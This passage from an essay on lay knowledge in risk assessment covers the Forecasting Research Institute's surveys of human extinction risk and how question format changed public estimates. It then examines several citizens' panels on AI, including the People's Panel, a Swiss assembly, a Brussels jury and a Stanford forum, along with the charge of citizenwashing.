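Krick also recognises that the standards are hard to apply. People usually judge scientists by their degrees, employers and publications, but lay people have no such credentials for their experience. One solution is to train and certify lay people, as some mental health services do with former patients who support current ones. The other is to consult organisations, such as patients' associations, that collect their members' experiences and can speak for more than one person.

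An association of parents who blame the vaccine would have made things worse in this case. If 1,000 parents pool their accounts, their individual biases may even out, but all of them have an autistic child who had the vaccine, so the group would still know nothing about children who became autistic without it. Its spokesperson would sound much more authoritative than a single mother but would have no better evidence about the cause.

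Training might have helped more if it had covered how to compare groups as well as how to tell one's story. Krick also warns against treating experience as purer than other knowledge. She notes that accounts of suffering can be especially hard to question, because doubting the account can feel like attacking the person. In 1998, a journalist would have found it easier to challenge the health minister than the mother of an autistic child.

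Krick's paper is a conceptual argument and does not test whether claims that meet her standards are more often true. The MMR case also shows that the usual signs of expertise can mislead. Wakefield had a degree, a hospital post and a paper in a famous journal. By Krick's standards, his weakness was a lack of impartiality, but readers in 1998 could not know about the lawyer's payments. They could still see that his paper had no comparison group, which was a reason to doubt its conclusion whoever had written it.

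Krick's demand for varied viewpoints would be more useful if it called for varied families as well as varied opinions. A group that included parents of healthy vaccinated children, healthy unvaccinated children and autistic unvaccinated children could begin to make the comparisons a cohort study makes. An association would find it hard to assemble such a group, because parents with nothing to report have little reason to join.

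## Public estimates of the probability of human extinction

Researchers who run a survey can choose whom to ask, whereas an association of worried parents hears mostly from families with something to report. Researchers can also ask lay people for a probability, as specialists give in a risk assessment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, asked specialists, proven forecasters and members of the public how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100.

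The public's first estimates looked sensible because they fell between those of the specialists and those of the forecasters. When the researchers asked the question in another form, the typical estimate fell by a factor of 750,000.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The institute reports that the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts. In another post, it gives the two figures the other way round. The experts typically worked on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or a similar danger at a university, laboratory or think tank.

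Panellists in the Delphi study of AI risks exchanged anonymous ratings and written reasons, whereas the tournament's participants argued with each other for months. They first made their forecasts alone, then debated in separate online teams of superforecasters and experts. In the third stage the organisers mixed the two groups, and in the fourth each team read the arguments of another. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions, according to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

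The Forecasting Research Institute could not score forecasts about 2100 for accuracy in 2022, so it rewarded participants for explanations that their teammates voted most useful and for predicting what other participants would forecast. People who can predict the forecasts of those they disagree with probably understand the opposing arguments. But a whole group can share a mistaken opinion, so predicting its forecasts well does not show that someone's own forecasts are accurate. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

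The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%, respectively. The two groups were furthest apart on AI. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3% among AI experts, and from 0.5% to 0.38% among superforecasters.

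Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed these figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He was reluctant to draw strong conclusions from the narrowing gap, because the experts may have been reacting to the news rather than to the superforecasters. The experts' estimate was also still about eight times the superforecasters'.

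Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give the peer-reviewed account of the tournament in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

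The experts were not a typical sample of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where extinction by AI is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the expert median reflects only the more persistent experts. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is therefore hard to interpret, but it has practical consequences. Clancy used the tournament's forecasts to work out whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used.

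### Two ways of asking the public

The institute also recruited several hundred people through Prolific, a paid survey website, and asked them about the same dangers. Their median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

According to Karger, the researchers then surveyed the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight or ten unlikely events with the true probability of each. They also asked for answers as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of the percentages used in the first survey. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government would reorganise its budget around AI if it accepted the first figure, but would spend more on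 road safety if it accepted the second.

One explanation is that the first answers were too high. People rarely use numbers below 1% in daily life, so many may write 1% or 2% to mean "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, who was head of the US Federal Trade Commission when a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she was an optimist and put it at about 15%.

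But the researchers may also have pushed the second answers too low. When they removed the least likely events from the list in a follow-up, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant that extinction is as unlikely as anything they could think of, in which case their answers depended on what the researchers put at the bottom of the list. Taken at face value, the median of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction is about 50 times less likely than a given person dying from lightning, which has a lifetime probability of roughly 1 in 300,000. Few people would defend this if someone pointed it out.

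The researchers changed both the list of examples and the answer format at once, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Readers disagreed about this online. One thought that odds alone would lower the answers, because people mostly see odds used for lotteries and percentages for elections. Another expected the examples to matter more. The researchers could settle this by dividing a new sample into four groups, two answering in percentages and two in odds, and showing the examples to one group of each pair.

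It is also unclear how far the problem affects specialists. An employee of the institute, giving a personal opinion in the same discussion, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the reader who had raised the question replied that a smaller effect could still be large. If the format changed experts' answers by a factor of only 100, their 3% would become 1 in 3,333. The participants also had background material that listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. As of the 2024 interview, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

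Karger thinks researchers can find out which format works best by using dangers with known frequencies. They could ask some people to give the annual risk of death by lightning as odds and others as a percentage, and see who comes closer. His team's first few hundred responses suggested that some methods produce more accurate answers. This test would be useful, but someone who can turn a vague sense of "rare" into the right number for lightning may still have no idea whether extinction by AI is rare.

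### Questions about different things

Some differences between survey estimates come from the outcome each survey asks about, not from how people handle numbers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked the audience of a Harvard University event about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The tournament asked only about extinction. Someone who expects people to survive under the rule of machines could consistently answer 30% to the first question and almost zero to the second.

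Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. In a 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a Rethink Priorities survey the same year, 66% said that extinction by AI within ten years was "not at all likely". Many people would probably agree with both statements, even though a newspaper could report the first poll as proof of public alarm and the second as proof of calm.

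Experts' answers depend on the question in the same way. After the tournament, the institute had 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI study the subject for 50 to 100 hours each. The worried group put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, and neither group changed its estimate much. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years, and counted a collapse of the population and of human wellbeing along with extinction, the worried group's estimate was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics thought the danger was real but much further away, which a survey about 2100 alone would not have shown.

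### Accuracy so far

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 forecasts had come due, counting each date in a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with what happened. Four of the 38 concerned AI. Three were about scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was about when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%.

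Across the four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups expected slower progress, but the superforecasters were further off. These errors are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because the same advance in large language models drove all four outcomes, and anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong on every question.

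On other questions, the experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts forecast that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

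The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this does not show that they also underestimated the risk of extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, and the most accurate quarter of participants did not hold a distinctive view about extinction. Someone who correctly predicts that AI will soon win mathematics medals may still be wrong about whether it will kill everyone.

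Members of the public did much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute put the short-term questions to a sample of educated lay people, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, which would place them at about the third percentile of participants. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also reports that both groups of participants were far ahead of the public. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the participants had months to read and argue, while the public answered a survey. But the survey shows how lay people answer without that preparation, and a policymaker who commissions a poll will get the same kind of answer.

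Lay people can do better with practice. According to Karger, ordinary people in earlier tournaments sponsored by the US government made forecasts that were as accurate as those of experts in some fields, and perhaps more accurate. Researchers identified the superforecasters through similar work, by scoring thousands of predictions and picking out the people who did best. In 2025 the superforecasters scored as well as the specialists, which is good evidence that people without specialist training can contribute to a forecast. But they showed this skill on questions that could be answered within a year or two. Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and extending the current trend.

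### The 2026 panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which collects monthly forecasts about AI and will run until 2028. It has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. The regular surveys cover the progress and effects of AI, while the institute handles catastrophic risks in separate projects. The panel can therefore test how well the public forecasts AI's development, but it cannot directly test the accuracy of public estimates of extinction risk.

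In the first three surveys, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. For example, experts predicted that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public predicted 10%. On average, experts gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would matter at least as much as electricity or the car did in the twentieth century, and the public gave 43%. These gaps are much smaller than the gap between 2% and 1 in 30 million, probably because people find it easier to put a number on working hours.

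In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, defined as AI better than a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical job. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's date as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The superforecasters had been the more sceptical group in 2022, when they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would declare by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with 9% from the AI experts.

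Most of the panel's questions are about 2030 or later, so few can be scored yet. Early signs suggest that the experts again expected too little progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent test results that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the public was further off on questions where it expected even less. But forecasters in a separate survey about 2025 overestimated AI systems' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives this error little weight because 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

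The panel has also had trouble with wording. The institute first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. The institute corrected its report. The panel included leading computer scientists and economists, so careful wording matters for experts as well as for the public.

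### When many weak guesses make a good one

Even if individual survey answers are poor, their average can be reliable under the right conditions. Condorcet showed why in 1785 for a vote between two answers, one of which is correct. Suppose that three people each have a 60% chance of choosing correctly, and that their errors are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such people is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

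Adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right if each voter is right more often than wrong, and less likely if each is wrong more often than right. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% of the time with 101.

The extinction survey can be treated as a majority vote on whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is greater than 1 in 1,000. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%, so most would have voted yes. When they answered in odds with examples, the median was 1 in 15 million, so most would have voted no. One of these majorities is wrong, and adding more respondents to both surveys would make each look more certain. Condorcet's theorem can't tell us which majority to trust unless we already know which format makes the average person more likely to be right than wrong.

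People's errors are also not independent. Suppose the true probability is 0.1%, and answering in percentages makes everyone's estimate 20 times too high. Individual errors then shift each estimate by up to a factor of three in either direction. The median of ten estimates will be around 2%, and the median of 10,000 will be almost exactly 2%. A larger sample cancels out the individual errors but not the shared one, and the narrow margin of error reported with the result covers only the individual errors.

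The tournament shows both effects. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, a large gain for very little effort. There was also weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, which individuals could not do. But taking the median could not cancel both groups' belief that AI would improve slowly, and the median did not beat a forecast that simply extended the current trend.

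### Does a varied crowd do better?

If shared errors are the problem, one remedy is to include people who think differently. Cremer and Kemp argue for a more diverse field using a simulation that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In the simulation, each problem solver searches a large circle of positions for the one with the highest value, using a few fixed step lengths of its own. When it can no longer improve, the next member of the group continues from there. The best individual solvers tend to use similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places. A randomly chosen group has a greater variety of steps, so one of its members is more likely to find a higher value.

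The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem Hong and Page attached to their simulation is close to trivial. The theorem assumes that wherever the search gets stuck short of the best answer, some available solver can improve on it. It also compares a varied group with top performers who are, in effect, copies of the same solver, so the varied group's win is unsurprising. She also thought the simulation showed the benefits of randomness more than those of diversity.

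In 2019 a group of philosophers including Patrick Grim and Daniel Singer changed the simulation. Hong and Page had assigned the values around the circle at random, so doing well in one place did not help a solver in the next. When the philosophers made neighbouring positions similar, as they are in most real subjects, the best solvers could beat the random group. Diversity is therefore most useful where there is little to be expert in. Someone who thinks that nobody has expertise in human extinction could take this as a reason to include the public. But the public would face the same obstacle as Cremer and Kemp's more varied scholars, since there is no score to show which estimate is better.

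Page also has a simpler result that does apply to numerical estimates. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose two people put a risk at 1% and 5%, and the true risk is 3%. Each is off by two percentage points, so their average squared error is 4. The variance is also 4, so their average has no error. If the true risk is 0.1%, their squared errors are 0.81 and 24.01, which average 12.41. Subtracting the variance of 4 leaves 8.41, so their average is off by 2.9 percentage points.

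In both cases the average is more accurate than the typical member's estimate. But when the truth is 0.1%, the average is much less accurate than the estimate of the person who said 1%, and the group has no way to tell which member that is. Variety guarantees only that the average is better than picking somebody at random, which is a low standard if the typical answer is wrong by a factor of a thousand. Adding the public to a group of specialists makes the average more accurate only if the public's errors offset the specialists'. So far, both the public and the experts have tended to underestimate AI progress.

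The two formats of the public survey also produced very different estimates, and this gap need not reflect differences between the people who answered. A sample could include farmers, nurses and retired engineers with very different views, but they would all see the same question and the same list of examples. The researchers would need to vary the questions as well as the people.

Averaging also makes local knowledge harder to find. Suppose that one of 500 respondents is the worker at the DNA firm who knows what happens on the night shift, and that she puts the risk of extinction at 10%, partly for this reason. The median would be almost the same without her, because unusual answers have little effect on a median. The institute did not ask the public for reasons, so nobody would learn about the night shift. The same researchers did ask tournament participants to explain their forecasts,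 and Karger saw people change a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. An assessor could use such a fact even if the number attached to it were worthless.

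## Citizens' panels and juries on AI

Citizens' panels ask residents, usually chosen by lot, to hear evidence for several days, discuss it and make recommendations. Members give reasons but rarely estimate probabilities, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for probabilities without asking for reasons. Panels also give members plenty of time to mention anything they know that the specialists have missed.

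Governments, universities and campaign groups have held several citizens' panels on AI since 2023. The members' recommendations mostly state preferences. Some reframe the issues, but they contain almost no facts that the organisers lacked. This may be as much because of how organisers design the panels as because of what the members know.

### How a panel works

The commissioner of a panel first writes its question, often called the charge. Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, a study of a citizens' jury in Brussels, explain that the method suits questions that offer a real choice with no clear right answer, involve trade-offs and value judgements, and are not purely technical. These conditions favour questions about what people prefer over questions about what they know. Whether fell sheep lose condition behind a fence has a right answer, so by these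 standards it would not go to a panel, even though the Cumbrian farmers had relevant knowledge.

Organisers then choose members by lot, which stops the sponsor from picking people who agree with it. They also set targets for age, sex and education so that the group resembles the population. But they can only draw from people who volunteer. In 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, sent letters to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 of them completed a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend an assembly. The organisers drew the 40 members from those 177, so more than 97% of the people who got a letter were never in the draw.

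The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often on the political right. The organisers gave some volunteers a higher chance of selection to correct for this, and the share with a degree fell from 49% of volunteers to 37.5% of members. They could not correct for people who never replied, and they suspect that some of these people felt they did not know enough about AI.

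Even perfectly random selection is a poor way to find people with rare knowledge. If one adult in 1,000 has learned about a particular danger through work, a random panel of 40 has about a 4% chance of including such a person (1 − 0.999⁴⁰). If one adult in ten has the relevant experience, the chance is over 98%. A panel is therefore likely to include someone who has had trouble with an automated benefits system or a chatbot, but very unlikely to include a worker at a DNA firm. An assessor who wants to hear from such a worker would do better to contact DNA firms directly.

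Members then learn about the subject from briefing papers and expert witnesses. They discuss it in small groups, where a facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks, and bring their proposals to the whole panel for amendment and a vote. The sponsor usually hires an outside organisation to run the process. By 2023 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had counted 733 such exercises, on subjects from water charges to climate policy.

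A fact that only one member knows, such as that the night shift approves orders without reading them, may be lost in this process. She has to convince her group that it matters. Because the fact is useful evidence but not a recommendation, the group then has to turn it into a proposal that most of the panel will support.

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where governments, companies and researchers discussed the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. The AI Fringe, a separate series of events held alongside it in London, aimed to include a wider range of people and cover more subjects. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say in how organisations use data, brought a panel of 11 people from across England to the Fringe.

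The panel met for four days, with facilitators from the firm Hopkins van Mil. Members tried generative AI tools, talked to scientists and questioned experts. On 2 November they attended sessions on AI and the future of work, then watched recordings of a Summit plenary, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023). They presented their recommendations the next day, after the Summit had ended.

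Connected by Data also had an independent evaluator, who collected anonymous feedback during the week so that the organisers could make adjustments. Such feedback can show whether members felt listened to, but it is less useful for judging whether they told the specialists anything new, which requires looking at the recommendations.

Tim Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists seven recommendations from the panel, most of which are preferences. Three concern who should make decisions. The members wanted a global governing body for AI that brings together citizens, impartial experts and governments, including those of poorer countries. They wanted a British system in which citizens help to make decisions, using evidence from scientists, companies and civil society. They also wanted the national conversation about AI to continue, with a role for the panel.

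To support the last of these, the members pointed out that citizens do jury service and are therefore "already trusted to make life-impacting and significant decisions". The argument has force because criminal juries decide questions of fact, but jurors weigh evidence that other people bring to court and may not investigate the case themselves. The comparison therefore supports letting citizens judge between experts who disagree, without showing that citizens have evidence of their own.

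Two recommendations mix preferences with factual claims. One is to teach people about AI at school, at work and at home, including about risks such as addiction to social media. Whether social media is addictive is a question of fact, though researchers were already studying it. The other is to help workers adapt through training, perhaps with a fund that employers pay into. Who should pay is a preference, but the proposal also assumes that AI will displace workers and that retraining will help them find other jobs. Labour economists can check both assumptions, for which the list gives no evidence.

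The sixth recommendation is to work together on a vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs. The priority questions the members had chosen two days earlier help explain it. Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3* (2023) reports that these questions emphasised where AI fits into the kind of life people value. The Summit was about how to make powerful AI safe, whereas the members' starting point also brings in harms from AI that works exactly as its makers intended. For example, an AI companion might be so pleasant that a lonely person stops seeing friends, and a safety test might find nothing wrong with it.

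The seventh is that everyone involved in AI should be transparent, for example by fitting models with something like an aircraft's "black box" recorder. This would protect a company's intellectual property but let others examine the record when something goes wrong. The wish for openness is a preference, but the example is about monitoring and depends on a factual claim that engineers can test, that such a record would help investigators find out what happened. The claim probably holds for a record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions, and much less for a record of its internal calculations, which are far harder to interpret than an altimeter reading. The idea may not have been the members' own. They praised the Summit's declaration for comparing AI with airlines and nuclear power, so they had heard about aviation safety that week.

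By this count, five of the seven recommendations are mainly preferences, one changes the framing, and one combines a preference with an idea that engineers could test. None reports a fact from a member's own work or life. Antony Walker, deputy head of the industry body techUK, told the panel that some of its points were already "very much part of the debate", and that the crucial one was the need to involve people. But the list may leave out the most useful material. Members did discuss their own experience during the week, and the lead facilitator, Henrietta Hopkins, called the recommendations the tip of the iceberg. The notes of the discussions are a better place to start looking for new facts.

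The panel's changes of framing are clearer in its review of the Summit and the Fringe. It wanted to hear more about AI and the climate, the power of technologists, the harm that AI is already doing through social media, and how citizens should be involved. It also wanted to hear more about weapons of mass destruction, which was its only mention of catastrophic harm. Whoever drafts the agenda for the next summit could use this list whether or not the panel's members understand how a language model works.

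### Forty people in French-speaking Switzerland

The Swiss assembly met for four days over two weekends in November 2025. The EPFL AI Center organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed the process. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the centre, explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland is doing about it. Members also heard from two national politicians and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++.

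Members of the assembly proposed the issues themselves instead of answering a narrow question from the organisers. By the end of the first weekend they had eight groups of issues, which they reduced to five: the role of the state, access and education, work, how to tell human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. For each issue they wrote proposals addressed to society and to politicians. The official total is 20, although the English edition lists 19.

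Most of the proposals are preferences about what the state should do, such as creating a federal office for AI and making AI providers pay when their products cause lasting job losses. Some depend on technical claims that the assembly had little chance to test. For example, members want a label that guarantees a human made the work, backed by a tamper-proof digital signature. A signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a person can sign a picture that an AI made. A specialist could have explained to the members in a few minutes that the label would need some other way to check how a work was made.

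The assembly also asked for lasting public funding for AI research and named EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model, among the possible recipients. The centre that organised the assembly and supplied its main speaker is part of EPFL. This does not prove that anyone steered the members. Of the 734 survey respondents, 57% already trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, although people who had been skilfully steered would also think the process was neutral.

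Members on average reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start. They may have learned that some of their fears were unfounded, or they may have absorbed the outlook of the people who briefed them. The assembly had no comparison group. A second group of 40 volunteers with different speakers could have shown how much the conclusions depended on the speakers, but it would have doubled the cost, which sponsors seldom pay.

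### A jury on electricity cuts

The Brussels jury considered a more specific case, a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households get electricity during a brownout, when the grid cannot supply everyone in full. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who worked on a research project studying the idea, wanted to know what principles and limits residents would set for the system.

The organisers advertised online and in the street, got about 100 volunteers and chose 20 by lot to match the population. Only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third, although the sessions were at weekends and the organisers paid people to attend. If a tenth of Brussels residents belong to a group that a power cut would harm especially badly, a random jury of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them, and a random jury of nine has a 61% chance.

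Each session lasted eight hours. A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence, and jurors took home a folder of reading. They wrote stories about good and bad futures with the system, and an image generator illustrated the stories. They ranked types of household and chose the values the system should respect. In one exercise they had to decide which of two fictional households should keep its power, knowing very little about either. The discussion became emotional, and jurors argued in terms of solidarity, vulnerability and fairness.

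The jury produced seven principles. The system must:

- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people
- cut nobody off without validating the situation
- exclude certain discriminatory data
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- be open to audit, in ordinary language
- take users' objections into account

Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the jury's list of principles looks like those written by expert committees, which the jury was supposed to improve on. The list also leaves the hardest questions open. If there is too little electricity for everyone's primary needs, the first principle cannot be met. Favouring disadvantaged people requires the system to know who they are, which is hard to do while collecting little data.

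It is hard to find anything in the paper that the organisers didn't already know. The strongest candidate is the rule against cutting anyone off without checking first. The rule would be valuable if official records often miss people such as patients who rely on breathing machines at home, and a juror who cares for such a patient might know how often this happens. But Pop Stefanija and Heyman don't report any juror giving such a reason. Their paper is about the method and not the jury's conclusions, so the 24 hours of transcripts may contain something the organisers didn't know.

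Jurors also seem to have concluded that some of these choices are too complex for an AI system, because it would reduce them to a yes or a no and ignore the details. This challenged the project's premise, but before the jury met, the organisers had told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all, since the project was about AI. One juror objected in a questionnaire that the main bias was "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who had themselves decided to rule out that debate, quote the objection and agree with it.

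The jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would reach decisions, but nobody could answer because it did not exist yet. This limited what they could contribute. Unlike the Cumbrian farmers, who knew both the sheep and the proposed fences, Brussels residents know their own households but can't say how an unspecified system would misjudge them. The people with the most relevant experience were probably members of local energy-sharing groups. The organisers did not invite any as witnesses, partly for practical reasons and partly, they concede, because of their assumptions about who counts as an expert.

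### The Stanford forum

In the largest of the four exercises, held online in November 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. The companies Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The lab used its own method, Deliberative Polling, in which a representative sample reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and puts questions to experts. The method aims to measure what the public would think if it were better informed, so it records participants' opinions and does not require them to agree.

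The forum considered how companies should develop and deploy these agents. According to *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became open to riskier uses with safeguards such as asking the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing them, and thought the public needed to understand agents better.

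These are mainly preferences, which are useful to a company designing a product. The view that approval makes a risky task acceptable also depends on the factual claim that people will read what they are approving. The night shift at the DNA firm is also a form of human approval. A company can test whether users read the requests, and a week of records is better evidence of this than a participant's opinion. Participants could still have contributed by describing what they do when an app asks for permission for the tenth time that day.

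If one person in 1,000 has a certain kind of experience, a group of 503 has about a 40% chance of including such a person, ten times the chance for a panel of 40. But, as in the extinction survey, that person's knowledge would probably be lost among hundreds of answers. The headline results don't include any individual's contribution. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the discussions underscored the importance of the company's "key focus areas". If so, they reassured Cohere and gave it little reason to change its plans.

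### The charge of "citizenwashing"

Critics suspect that some sponsors hold panels mainly to obtain this kind of endorsement. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, call this citizenwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. They observed two panels in Brussels, each held over three weekends. The European Commission's panel on virtual worlds brought together 150 people from across the European Union in early 2023. The Belgian government's panel on AI brought together 60 Belgians between February and April 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council. The consultancy Missions Publiques helped to organise both. Petit and Oleart argue that the panels built support for existing EU policies, and that large technology companies had helped to shape those policies.

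Some of Petit and Oleart's evidence comes from the questions the panels were asked. The Commission asked what should guide "the development of desirable and fair virtual worlds", which takes for granted that someone should develop them. The Belgian panel was asked how AI should evolve in Europe, what its risks and opportunities are, and what politicians and companies should focus on for the next five years. In Petit and Oleart's view, this also ruled out discussing whether AI should be developed at all.

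They also criticise the information that members received. In the panel on virtual worlds, much of the expert input came from the Commission's own staff, and the organisers played a promotional video by the carmaker Renault without telling members what it was. Members submitted questions early on but got answers only after they had begun drafting, alongside joke answers from an improvised theatre group. In the last working session, one member was still asking what the metaverse was. The Belgian organisers gave no introductory briefing on AI, but handed out a list of books, films and television series that included *Blade Runner 2049* and a book by Microsoft's president. More than 40 experts took part, but Petit and Oleart found no trade unions or critical groups working on data rights among them.

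The strongest evidence that the organisers had an outcome in mind comes from the last session in Belgium. Members had been critical of AI in the early sessions, and the organisers told Petit and Oleart that they had changed the choice of experts to "re-balance" this. On another occasion, a member asked why a talk on AI in warfare had covered Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians. A moderator cut the member off, although the expert later briefly addressed the point.

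The evidence from the recommendations is weaker. More than a quarter of the 23 on virtual worlds concerned research, innovation and the labour market, while only one mentioned penalties for companies and only one mentioned binding law. The Belgian panel's nine "visions" mentioned risks and worries 14 times but gave priority to European leadership and competitiveness. Petit and Oleart see the organisers' influence in these priorities. But many Europeans want jobs and successful companies without any prompting, and Petit and Oleart accept that agreement between a panel and existing policy isn't a problem in itself. To show that the framing caused these priorities, someone would have to give a similar group a different charge and different experts and compare the results.

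They also acknowledge that their method involves interpretation and that, at the Belgian panel, they could follow only the French-speaking working groups, though they attended the joint sessions and compared notes with other observers. They agree that every panel has to narrow its subject somehow, and say they reject this minimal kind of panel, not public deliberation in general.

A defender of the panels could add that 60 people cannot reconsider all of AI policy in six days, and that EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, two months before the Belgian panel first met. The Belgian organisers also described their panel as a message to society, not only to politicians. These points are a fair defence against the charge that the panel changed no laws, but they do not address the complaint about replacing the experts.

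For a risk assessor, the criticism matters even if nobody intended to mislead. A panel's conclusion that AI is acceptable is useful only if its members could have concluded otherwise. The People's Panel chose its own priority questions and the Swiss assembly chose its own issues, so both had more room to object than the Brussels jury or the two EU panels. But members who are free to choose an issue still need information about it, and the Swiss members relied heavily on one speaker.

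### What the panels said about catastrophe

None of these panels was about catastrophic AI risk, and none estimated its likelihood. The People's Panel came closest to discussing it in its review of the Summit, where it asked for more about "practical safety systems to address AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction". The members accepted the hazard that the Summit had been called to discuss and wanted to know what would stop it. In the virus example, this means asking whether the safeguards, the suppliers' checks and the hospitals' surveillance work. An assessment has to answer that question, but the panel offered no answer.

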